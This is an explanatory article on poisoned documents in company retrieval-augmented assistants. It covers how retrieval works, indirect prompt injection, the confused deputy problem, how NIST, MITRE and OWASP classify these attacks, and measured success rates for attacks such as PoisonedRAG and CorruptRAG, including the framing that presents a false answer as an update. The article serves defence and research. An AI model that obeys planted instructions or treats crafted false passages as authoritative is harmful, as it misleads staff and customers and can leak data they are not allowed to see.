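# Poisoned documents in company knowledge bases: misinformation, changes of persona and data leaks

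## How a company assistant answers from internal documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term researchers introduced in 2020, a language model answers from passages that a search system looks up when someone asks a question. Companies use RAG to build assistants for their staff and customers. A model's training data does not contain a company's internal rules, prices or case files, so the company gathers these in a searchable collection, the knowledge base, and software adds the most relevant pieces to each question before passing it to the model. Much of RAG's appeal is that a company can change its assistant's answers by editing a document, without retraining the model. Anyone else who can add or edit documents can also change the answers, and a document they add or alter for that purpose is called a poisoned document.

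The insurance industry has unusually precise figures on how common this design is. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance and pensions authority, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries, nearly two-thirds of which were already using generative AI. According to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary of the results by the law firm DLA Piper, 38% of respondents use RAG, 21% use fine-tuning (further training of the model on internal data) and 27% use neither. About 64% of the applications serve internal work, and the other 36% face customers. Most of the insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so the share whose staff rely on such an assistant every day is probably lower than 38%.

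Broader surveys do not count RAG separately. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use some kind of AI.

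### Splitting and indexing the documents

Staff at a fictional insurer ask an assistant about coverage rules, deadlines and open claims. The assistant's knowledge base holds 200,000 passages from a policy wiki, shared drives, customer-service tickets and staff email. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from such sources to an answer into six stages: the sources themselves, indexing, retrieval, assembly of the text for the model, generation, and delivery of the response. The first two happen before anyone asks a question.

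To index the documents, software first cuts each one into passages, often a paragraph or a few paragraphs long. A short passage isolates one fact but may lose its context, such as a heading that limits the fact to business customers. A longer passage keeps that context but takes up more of the space available in the prompt. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of usually hundreds of numbers or more. The model is trained so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

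This lets a search find text that shares no words with the question. Microsoft, whose Microsoft 365 Copilot is a widely used assistant of this kind, gives the example of an employee looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also covers related words such as "excited" and "amazed".

### Choosing the top k passages

Suppose a claims handler at the insurer asks how long a customer has to report water damage. The embedding model converts the question into a vector too, and the retriever, the component that ranks passages, compares that vector with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p,

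$$
\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}
$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

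Three numbers per vector are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be q = (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and let the index hold three passages:

| Passage | Vector p | q · p | Length of p | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page on deadlines for reporting water damage | (4, 0, 3) | 14 | 5 | 14 / 15 ≈ 0.93 |
| Customer's ticket about a late claim for a burst pipe | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 | 8 / 9 ≈ 0.89 |
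| Parking rules at head office | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 / 9 ≈ 0.33 |

The retriever passes only the best few passages, the top k, to the model. With k = 2, the model receives the wiki page and the ticket but not the parking rules. If the insurer sets k = 5 for its full index, the model receives five of the 200,000 passages, and the rest have no influence on that answer.

The formula does not account for who wrote a passage, when they wrote it, or whether anyone approved it. The customer's ticket scores almost as high as the official page because both concern late reports of water damage. Commercial products add other signals. Microsoft, for example, combines vectors with keyword matching and ranks results partly by information about the user and the user's close colleagues. These signals help to find relevant material, but they don't measure its accuracy either.

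### From passages to an answer

The software then combines the operator's standing instructions (the assistant's role, its tone and what it should refuse), the top k passages and the handler's question into one text, called the prompt. According to Microsoft, Copilot consults the index, sends this modified prompt to the language model, and consults the index again for post-processing before returning the response to the user. In this basic design, the model answers from the prompt and what it learned in training, and does no searching itself.

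Many assistants cite the documents they use. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented clothing company whose sales director asks Copilot about jacket sales in one region. The response includes the revenue figures, the name of the sales report and its author, and a link to the file. Readers can use the link to check that the figures match the report, but this doesn't tell them whether the report is correct.

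The assistant can get the handler's question wrong even without an attacker. Suppose the wiki gives customers 30 days, but the customer claims in the ticket that someone promised 60 over the phone. Both numbers are now in the prompt. A good model will usually follow the wiki page if the prompt labels it as official policy, but many systems supply little more than a title with each passage, which leaves the model to judge by the wording alone.

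### Who can write to the index

At the insurer, underwriters and claims staff maintain the wiki, and contractors have accounts on the shared drives. Customers add text to the knowledge base whenever they open a ticket, and anyone who knows an employee's email address can add to it by sending a message. Few of these people think of themselves as contributing to the assistant's answers, and the company may not see them that way either.

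Connecting other systems allows more people's text into the index. Microsoft's list of sources for Copilot's index includes ServiceNow tickets, Confluence wiki pages, issues from the project tracker Jira, Salesforce customer records, file shares and several kinds of database. Once the insurer connects its ticket system, text that a customer typed into a web form sits in the same index as the underwriting manual.

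How a text enters the system also determines whose answers it can affect. Microsoft keeps an index for each user and one for the whole organisation. It indexes email only at the user level, does not index shared mailboxes, and adds connected sources to the organisation-wide index. In such a system, an outsider's email to a claims handler can affect the answers that handler receives, while a ticket can affect the answers given to every employee who has access to the tickets.

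### Permissions and index lag

Microsoft limits its assistant's searches to content that the person asking can already open, using the same access rules as the rest of its office software. If only the personnel department can read the insurer's salary files, a claims handler who asks about salaries receives nothing from them. Administrators can weaken this protection by accident. According to Microsoft's guidance on connectors, if they set a connected source to "allow everyone", all staff can see its content in the index, whatever the permissions in the original system.

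The filter checks who may read a passage but does not check who wrote it. The burst-pipe ticket passes because claims handlers are allowed to read tickets.

An index is a copy of the company's files, and it lags behind them. Under Microsoft's published schedule for SharePoint, its system for shared documents, new files on a site that two or more people can open enter the index once a day, while edits to files already in the index take effect at once. Someone can therefore change the assistant's answers sooner by altering an existing wiki page than by uploading a new one, and defenders who review only new files will miss this faster route.

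Changes to permissions can also be delayed. Microsoft warns that those made on connected sources may take up to 24 hours to appear in Copilot, because the software updates permissions only when it rereads the whole source. Microsoft has since launched a change that allows more frequent updates, according to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025). Without it, if the insurer restricts a set of disputed claims on Monday afternoon, the assistant may keep quoting them to ordinary handlers until Tuesday.

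RoyChowdhury and colleagues found in 2024 that a document could still alter Copilot's responses after its owner had deleted it. An insurer that removes a false page from its wiki therefore cannot assume that the assistant's answers are right again, and has to check by asking the same question again.

### One channel for instructions and documents

The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That sequence includes the operator's instruction to follow the wiki, the customer's ticket and the handler's question. A developer can put headings or markers around the retrieved passages, but these are also tokens in the sequence.

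In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, someone types a database command into a web form field meant for, say, a name, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. Language models can't be fixed this way, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database handles instructions and data differently, but inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

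His example is a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the tool to approve the application, and the model may obey it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it processes as if they came from the user or operator. Developers can train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, mark retrieved text as data, or screen it for suspicious content. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as fully as programmers can now prevent SQL injection, though research on the problem is active. In present systems, the model tends to treat the insurer's instructions differently from a customer's ticket, and training can strengthen that tendency, but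 no part of the software enforces it.

### The confused deputy

The other weakness concerns whose authority the assistant uses. In computer security this is known as the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare, where customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write to files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

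Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them separate. A company assistant has a related problem. At Tymshare, the person who ran the program also misdirected it, whereas at the insurer, whoever wrote one of the passages misdirects the assistant, and the person who runs it is the likely victim.

Suppose an insurer lets claims managers, but not customers, see the reserve on a claim, which is the sum set aside to pay it. When a manager asks the assistant about a claim, the search runs with the manager's permissions, so the prompt may well contain both the customer's ticket and the reserve, even though every access check has worked as intended. If the ticket contains an instruction and the model follows it, the model is applying the customer's instruction to a figure the customer isn't allowed to see.

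RoyChowdhury and colleagues apply the same analysis to Copilot with an employee as the attacker. The attacker only has to be able to store a document where the victim's searches will find it, and needs no rights over the victim's other files. They also observe that vendors' security documentation focuses on outsiders and contains little about insiders.

Hardy's remedy was to give programs capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would then write debugging output with the user's token and statistics with its own. Sentences in a prompt have no comparable token carrying their author's authority. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to use conventional software to limit what the system can do once it has been misled. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a company cannot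 tolerate the remaining risk.

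## What makes a document poisoned

Suppose the claims handler asks again how long customers have to report water damage, and the assistant now answers 60 days instead of 30, citing the wiki page, which does give 60. Someone may have changed the page to get a late claim paid, or the insurer may have extended the deadline last week, in which case the answer is correct. Either way, an editor changed a document so that other people would get a different answer, which is how people normally use a knowledge base.

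A definition therefore has to depend on what the operator wants. A poisoned document is content in the knowledge base that someone deliberately placed or altered to make the assistant give someone else an output the operator would not want. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a similar condition in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In what it calls an integrity violation, the attacker makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker.

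Content in the knowledge base means anything the retriever can return, from a wiki page to the comment field of a ticket. The attacker does not need write access to the index. *Runtime conventional security threats*, part of a guide by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of an attacker who plants an invented return policy by including it in a request to a support team. One of the company's AI agents saves a summary in a shared store of product knowledge, and other agents repeat the policy to customers until someone finds the entry and removes it.

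The words "someone else" exclude an employee who uploads a file to steer the answers to her own questions. The condition about the operator distinguishes sabotage from maintenance. Edit access alone doesn't make a change maintenance, because a wiki editor may be allowed to edit the deadlines page but not to extend a deadline. If the insurer itself publishes a false deadline to mislead customers, it is deceiving them, but the document doesn't count as poisoned.

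A planted passage is poisoned even if the attack has not succeeded. Whoever cleans the index should remove even a passage that has never reached the top k, because a differently worded question may retrieve it later.

### Other causes of the same wrong answer

The handler who reads "60 days" can't tell from the answer alone what went wrong. One possibility is poisoned training data. Developers of large models collect text from many sources, and NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. The model then learns the false content and stores it in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer can test for this by asking the question with retrieval switched off. If the model still gives the false answer, deleting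 documents from the knowledge base won't correct it.

If a company fine-tunes a model on its wiki and also uses the wiki for retrieval, one false page can affect both the model's weights and the retrieval index. Removing the page corrects the index, but the model keeps whatever it learned from the page during fine-tuning.

An honest mistake is harder to separate, because the passage may be identical to a planted one. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) doesn't separate them and includes unintentional data poisoning. That is reasonable for someone cleaning the index, since a typing error can mislead the handler as badly as a lie. The distinction matters more to an investigator, because the page's owner can correct a mistake, but after an attack the company also has to find out what else the same account has edited and who acted on the false answers.

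The model may also have invented the deadline, which researchers call hallucination. The record of retrieved passages usually shows whether it did. If none of them mentions 60 days, the deadline did not come from a document. A citation is weaker evidence, because attackers can make an assistant give a wrong citation, invent one, or correctly cite a document that the attacker supplied, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by a US non-profit research organisation. Someone has to open the cited file and look for the claim.

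In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person asking the question and types the instructions into the conversation, so they appear in the conversation log while the documents look normal. In indirect prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the attacker is a third party.

An attacker can also extract confidential data by asking repeated questions. This doesn't change the documents, so they look normal and a search for altered files finds nothing. NIST reports that for certain models and datasets, researchers recovered more than 60% of the operators' hidden instructions with a small set of fixed questions. The same methods work on retrieved text, and sometimes a user can get full database rows that the assistant should only summarise just by asking for them. The potential loss is large because, as MITRE notes, a RAG database can include most of an organisation's internal documents. The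 remedies are tighter permissions and monitoring for unusual patterns of questions.

### Evidence and instructions

Early work on prompt injection mostly concerned users who typed instructions into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, introduced the term indirect prompt injection and showed that an attacker could put the instructions in a web page or email for a model to read. NIST's taxonomy includes several effects that researchers demonstrated this way, such as false summaries, suppressed sources and emails that instruct an assistant to forward them to the user's contacts.

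A poisoned document can work without containing an instruction. If someone changes the deadline on a wiki page from 30 days to 60, the model treats the page as evidence and reports the new figure as it would a correct one. But a customer's ticket saying that assistants should leave out the deadline when they discuss water damage works only if the model treats that text as an instruction.

A model that used retrieved passages only as information, and never obeyed them, would ignore the customer's instruction but still answer "60 days". A careful employee would wonder why a ticket contains orders for software, but the altered wiki page would probably fool her too.

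Most of the defences NIST lists for indirect prompt injection concern instructions. Developers can train models to follow a hierarchy of trust, write prompts that mark some text as untrusted, or filter instructions out of third-party material. NIST says current measures do not offer full protection. But even if models could reliably tell instructions from data, which David C says they cannot, the false deadline would remain.

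| Defence | Against false evidence | Against planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark retrieved text as data, or train the model to put the operator's instructions first | No help: a false page is still false when the software labels it correctly | Helps, but some attacks get through |
| Filter out passages that read like commands | No help: a false policy reads like a true one | Helps, though attackers can disguise the text |
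| Compare the answer with an official record | Helps where such a record exists | Helps only if the instruction changes a fact that the record covers |
| Limit what the assistant can send, open or change | Little help if a person acts on the false answer | Limits leaks and unwanted actions even when the model obeys |
| Control and record who can add or edit documents | Helps | Helps |

A product that detects prompt injection therefore protects a company against only part of the problem. Only the measure in the table's last row helps against both kinds of passage in general, but a company that indexes customers' tickets has already let strangers write to its knowledge base.

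MITRE notes that an attacker can write content to match users' questions, so that the retriever selects it, and either add an instruction or rely on the content alone. MITRE also describes a false entry, which is text inside an ordinary document that the model mistakes for a separate search result. The attacker may be able to give the entry its own title, author and date. Monitoring tools can miss it, and nobody can delete it directly, because it exists only as part of another document. Asking the model to prefer official or recent sources would otherwise help against false evidence, but the model can follow that rule correctly and still choose a false entry. To prevent this, the software must supply the author and date from its own records, and the model must be able to tell those labels from the text of a passage.

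### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security specialists usually sort harms by whether an attacker corrupts information, blocks access to it or exposes it. These are harms to integrity, availability and confidentiality. NIST uses the same categories for AI systems but calls the last one "privacy". The false deadline harms integrity. A ticket that makes the assistant refuse every question about water damage harms availability, and one that makes it reveal the reserve for a disputed claim harms confidentiality.

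NIST counts an instruction that stops a chatbot from using its search function as an attack on availability, but it counts the suppression of particular sources as an attack on integrity. The first is easier for users to notice. A handler who gets no answer knows that something is wrong and can open the wiki herself, but she has no reason to do so when a fluent answer leaves out an exclusion.

NIST has no separate category for a change of persona. If a planted document makes the assistant sneer at a bereaved customer, the case falls under integrity in NIST's definitions, because the assistant no longer behaves as its operator intended. NIST discusses writing style and role-play mainly as ways users try to get round a model's refusals. A company that builds its risk register from NIST's categories could easily leave out damage to its brand.

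The categories can also overlap. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a threat model of a generic RAG system, lists poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as separate risks. At the insurer, poisoning could be the means of disclosure. Leaks usually need an instruction, since the assistant has to do something with the data, but false evidence might be enough in some systems. If someone adds a page stating that reserves are public, an assistant that serves customers and has access to the figures might disclose them.

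### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify it

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls training data can carry out data poisoning, and one who controls resources that the model reads at runtime can carry out indirect prompt injection. A wiki page is such a resource, so NIST lists "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Its first example is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attack called "knowledge corruption" that gets the model to accept false statements as evidence. NIST's classification is consistent about how the text reaches the model, but the term "prompt injection" suggests that the text contains instructions, and it may not. A reader could conclude that tools against prompt injection will catch a false deadline in a document that contains no instructions.

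MITRE avoids this by giving RAG Poisoning its own entry, which covers false or misleading information as well as malicious instructions. It has separate entries for prompt injection and for the ways text gets in, including email, shared documents and ticketing systems. Another entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covers content that reaches an agent through one of its tools. For the insurer, the same false page could belong under RAG Poisoning if the assistant finds it in the index, or under AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning if the assistant fetches it with a tool. In the catalogue's July 2026 version, MITRE rates RAG Poisoning as "demonstrated". It rates direct prompt injection one step higher, as "realized", which means attackers have used it in real incidents.

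The 2025 edition of OWASP's list of ten risks addresses poisoning in several entries. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) covers manipulated training data and "embedding data", which could include an indexed wiki page. The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses also includes data poisoning, and gives the example of a CV containing a hidden instruction, a standard case of indirect prompt injection. One of OWASP's remedies for poisoned training data is to keep users' text in a vector database, where a company can correct it without retraining the model. This protects the model's weights, but the assistant may then retrieve one user's text for others.

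| Case | NIST | MITRE | OWASP, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| False deadline that someone planted | Indirect prompt injection (knowledge base poisoning) | RAG Poisoning | Data poisoning, under vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Planted instruction in a ticket | Indirect prompt injection | RAG Poisoning and indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, and data poisoning in the CV example |
| Outdated page, no attacker | Outside the taxonomy | Outside the catalogue | Unintentional data poisoning |

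There is a similar disagreement about intent in definitions of prompt injection. An older version of OWASP's *LLM01* defined it as something an attacker does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) summarises the newest definition, which also counts input from a legitimate user if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. NIST and MITRE, by contrast, assume an adversary.

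OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list in August and links its risks to the NIST and MITRE frameworks. The list still ranks data and model poisoning (fifth), misinformation (seventh) and vector and embedding weaknesses (ninth) separately, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). Counts of poisoning incidents based on the three organisations' categories are therefore hard to compare, unless whoever counts them also records whether there was an attacker and whether the text contained an instruction.

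### Hard cases

Deliberately leaving a page outdated does not poison it, because poisoning requires someone to place or alter something. Suppose a wiki manager knows that the insurer withdrew its 60-day deadline in March, but ignores two reminders to update the page because a friend has a late claim. His intent is bad and the assistant's answer is wrong, but the page is not poisoned. It would be if he had removed an "archived" label or changed the expiry date. If neglect counted as poisoning, any neglected page could be a suspected attack, and large companies have thousands of those. An investigator would find an outdated rule on the page and no activity in the edit history, so only the ignored reminders would point to the manager.

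A document can be poisoned even if every sentence in it is true. For example, an employee who favours one repair firm might write a page that lists eight genuine complaints about its rival and leaves out all the praise. The page is poisoned if he wrote it to turn the answers his colleagues get against the rival, but it is a normal complaints file if his manager requested one. To tell which, an investigator needs the records he left out and some idea of who asked for the page.

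An email can be poisoned even if nobody reads it. An outsider might email a claims handler a false deadline, hoping that the handler's assistant will repeat it. Even if the handler never opens the email and the assistant never retrieves it, it is poisoned once it enters the assistant's index. If the spam filter stops it first, it is only an attempt. The same false deadline in an email from a confused customer would be a mistake, not poisoning. If the handler never saw the email, an investigator has to trace it through the mail server's records, which may lead only to a forged address.

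The text itself can be enough to show that a document is poisoned. For example, a supplier might write on its product page that AI assistants should recommend it above its competitors. Human buyers have no use for that sentence, so it is clearly meant to influence AI assistants. Once the insurer indexes the page, it is a poisoned document, even if the supplier regards the line as marketing and has never heard of this insurer. A visible line has the same purpose as one hidden in white text, though hiding it would make the supplier look worse. Ordinary praise for the product, written for customers, would not count. The investigator still has to check the context, since a security trainer might quote the same line in a course for staff.

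That course is a legitimate document full of instructions, and so is any manual that directs readers to open a form and approve a payment. A model may obey these instructions by accident, with the same result as an attack. The manual is not poisoned, because nobody intended that result, and the fault lies in how the system handles retrieved text. The content of such documents can mislead an investigator. A filter that looks for commands will flag many harmless manuals, and staff who see enough false alarms will start to ignore the filter's warnings.

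The marketing department's style guide is the hardest of these cases, because the department wants to change what the assistant writes to other people. The guide asks for cheerful, informal language everywhere, and the assistant uses it in a letter about a death claim. OWASP describes a milder case with no attacker, in which an assistant with retrieval gives correct but cold advice to a person overwhelmed by student debt. The insurer gave the marketing department authority over tone, so the guide is an error of judgement, which the company can fix by limiting where the guide applies. If a contractor with a grudge uploaded the same guide to embarrass the insurer, it would be poisoned, and an investigator with only the text could not tell the difference.

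## Whether one document can change an answer

A single poisoned passage makes up 0.0005% of the insurer's index of 200,000. That share says little about the danger, because the model reads only the top k passages for each question, and a poisoned passage that gets that far may be one of five. For the document to cause harm, four things have to happen:

1. The document enters the index.
2. The retriever selects it for someone's question.
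3. The model believes or obeys it, even if honest passages in the same prompt contradict it.
4. A person or another system acts on the answer.

Call these events I, R, M and A. Each depends on the ones before it, so the risk attached to a single question is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$
P(\text{harm})=P(I)\times P(R\mid I)\times P(M\mid I,R)\times P(A\mid I,R,M)
$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If each of the four probabilities were 1/2, their product would be 1/16. The product can't be larger than its smallest factor, so a company can reduce the risk by making any one of the four events rare, whichever is cheapest.

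Researchers have mostly measured the two middle factors. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of tested questions on which the assistant gives the output the attacker wanted. Because they place the poisoned text in the index themselves and stop once the answer appears, this rate estimates P(R | I) × P(M | I, R), not the overall chance of harm.

### Entry into the index

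The experiments assume that an attacker can get a document into the knowledge base. In *PoisonedRAG*, first posted in 2024, Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who edits Wikipedia, runs a website or works for the company. They cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but did not try any of these routes. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether a real system would give an attacker the access the attack needs.

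P(I) depends on accounts and connectors rather than on the language model. When a customer of the insurer opens a ticket, P(I) is close to 1, since the software indexes tickets automatically. A stranger would need a stolen account or an accomplice on the staff to change the wiki page on deadlines, so P(I) may be very small there. An employee, like the attacker in ConfusedPilot, often already has access. A company can estimate P(I) by listing who can write to each source, without running experiments on the model.

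### Five poisoned passages for five places

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a successful attack. The poisoned text must resemble the question closely enough to rank among the top k results (the retrieval condition), and a model shown only that text must give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). They wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition.

PoisonedRAG tested 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections: Natural Questions, which consists of real web searches with answers in Wikipedia; HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article; and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. For each question, the attacker chose a false answer and added five texts supporting it to a knowledge base of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker could not see the knowledge base, the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2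 as the model, the assistant gave the false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO.

The researchers also tested the two parts separately. Texts that only resembled the question filled the top five places on Natural Questions, but the assistant gave the false answer 3% of the time. Texts that only stated the falsehood took about half of the places and led to the false answer for 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, these texts took nearly all the places and led to the false answer every time, so an attacker does not always need to tune a text for the retriever.

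The poisoning also had little effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 of them, the retriever returned a poisoned text for fewer than 1%, and at most 0.4% of the answers changed. If an assistant gets only one deadline wrong, its other answers give users no reason to suspect the index.

However, these high success rates came from a test in which the attacker supplied five passages and the retriever passed five to the model. On Natural Questions, poisoned texts filled 96% of those places, so the model usually saw no other passages. Models are designed to repeat an answer that all their evidence supports. The experiment showed that an attacker can flood the search results, but it hardly tested whether a model would follow one false passage when it also had an accurate one.

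An appendix to the same paper goes some way towards answering this. The researchers fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five that the model received:

| Poisoned passages among the five | Attack success rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35–54% |
| 2 | 56–76% |
| 3 | 75–91% |
| 4 | 87–93% |
| 5 | 93–100% |

One poisoned passage is therefore much weaker than five, but it still changed between a third and a half of the answers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) examined the top five results for Natural Questions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found that, for most questions, only one passage contained the correct answer. On that collection, a poisoned passage among five often appears alongside only one correct passage and some irrelevant text.

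There is also evidence that injecting multiple passages was partly unnecessary. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined 92 successful PoisonedRAG attacks and found that in 91 of them, at least one of the injected passages was enough by itself. When the study split the false claim between passages, so that the model had to combine them, the attack worked for only 27 of 311 questions with a small model, Llama 3 8B. PoisonedRAG seems to succeed more through individual persuasive passages than through their combined effect. However, an attacker with only one attempt would have to know in advance which passage would work.

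### One passage against honest ones

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares several authors with the benchmarking paper, describes CorruptRAG, an attack that uses one text per question. The text states the false answer and presents the correct one as out of date, which is meant to make the model discount the unpoisoned passages next to it. On the same three collections, with k = 5, the attack succeeded for 84–98% of questions across four OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, compared with 48–83% for PoisonedRAG when limited to one text.

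The experiment also compared false evidence with planted instructions. A single text that told the model what to answer succeeded for 64–95% of questions, so a well-written false passage did at least as well as an instruction in most cases on these models. Using a language model to screen the text for attacks cut the success rate of planted instructions on Natural Questions from 78% to 6%. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed above 90% because its passage claims that a fact has changed and doesn't give the model an instruction.

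The poisoned texts in these tests had little correct text to compete with. In a sample of 50 questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. When the researchers supplied more correct text, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded for about 80% of questions. Adding correct passages helps more against a poisoned text that only contradicts them than against one that gives a reason to disregard them.

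ToxicRAG, from September 2026, takes the explanation further with a single document that describes invented events overturning the old answer and several authorities endorsing the new one. Lu and colleagues report success rates of 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO. Attacks on MS-MARCO failed mainly because the retriever returned a poisoned document for only 66% of the questions. The models must have given the false answer in roughly nine out of ten cases where they received the document written for it.

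A company can't simply apply these success rates to its own assistant, because they depend on the combination of model, index and questions tested. The four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each figure comes from a single run. The Natural Questions index held only 115–127 clean passages, to which the researchers added 100 poisoned ones, one for each question. Nearly half the passages that the retriever returned were also poisoned, although most of these concerned other questions. In the same set-up, one version of CorruptRAG scored 55–77%, well below its range in the original study.

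*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) is the broadest test of documents that give the model instructions rather than false information. The study tested whether one malicious document could make 11 models answer "Yes" to questions from 11 datasets, and the success rate was often close to 100%. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than those without such training. Companies will usually choose one of these more vulnerable models because they want an assistant that follows instructions.

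### The same passage in four system designs

These experiments all mainly used the basic design, in which the software retrieves once and the model answers once. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared that design with three others, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It used 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and a knowledge base of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, with one poisoned passage per question. Korn kept only questions for which the top ten results included a passage known to contain the answer, so the model always had correct evidence available.

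The basic design passes ten passages to the model. In the agentic design, the model decides when to search and can reword its query or look for confirmation. The debate design, a reimplementation of MADAM-RAG, gives each of the ten passages to a separate instance of the model. These instances argue over several rounds, and another instance writes the final answer. The recursive design collects every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600, and the model writes small programs to search and compare them.

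Each design faced two kinds of poisoned passage. One was a plain false statement in the style of an encyclopedia, much like an honest error. The other was a CorruptRAG text giving the same false answer. The success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack, and for which it had the poisoned passage in its context:

| Design | Correct answers without an attack | Success of the plain false passage | Success of the CorruptRAG passage |
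|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The basic, agentic and recursive designs are equally accurate when nobody attacks them, but their resistance to attack differs by up to 57.5 percentage points. A company choosing between them would not see this difference in an ordinary accuracy test.

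The debate design looks safe but not very useful. Even on clean inputs, it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions. In 29.6% of cases it offered several answers without choosing, and in 11.7% it gave none. Few employees would keep using an assistant like that. Korn warns that the reimplementation differs from the original system, which performed better in its developers' tests, so the result shouldn't count against debate in general.

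It is also unclear why the recursive design did so well. It may reason better about contradictions, or the poisoned passage may have less influence among 2,600 others than among ten. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Dilution probably isn't the full explanation, since the larger context also included the plain false passage more often (about 94.5% of the time, against 61.5% for the other designs) and the design still resisted it. The recursive design is slow, with a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, against 6.4 for the basic design and 11.0 for the agentic one.

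Korn's figures also roughly fit the formula. The basic design retrieved the plain false passage for about 61.5% of questions and gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives 32.0%, close to the measured success rate of 32.8% over all questions. The difference comes from false answers the assistant gave without retrieving the passage.

The CorruptRAG passage reached the model almost every time and succeeded for 83.0% of all questions in the basic design, a gain of 50.2 points over the plain one. Some of that gain comes from better retrieval and some from more persuasive wording. To separate them, Korn took the set Q of questions for which the system had retrieved both kinds of passage and compared their success rates there:

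$$
\text{framing effect}=\text{ASR}_{\text{CorruptRAG}}(Q)-\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}(Q)
$$

ASR stands for attack success rate. Whatever remains of the total gain is the retrieval effect.

| Design | Total gain, in points | From framing | From retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50.2 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agentic | 34.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 | −1.8 | 19.5 |

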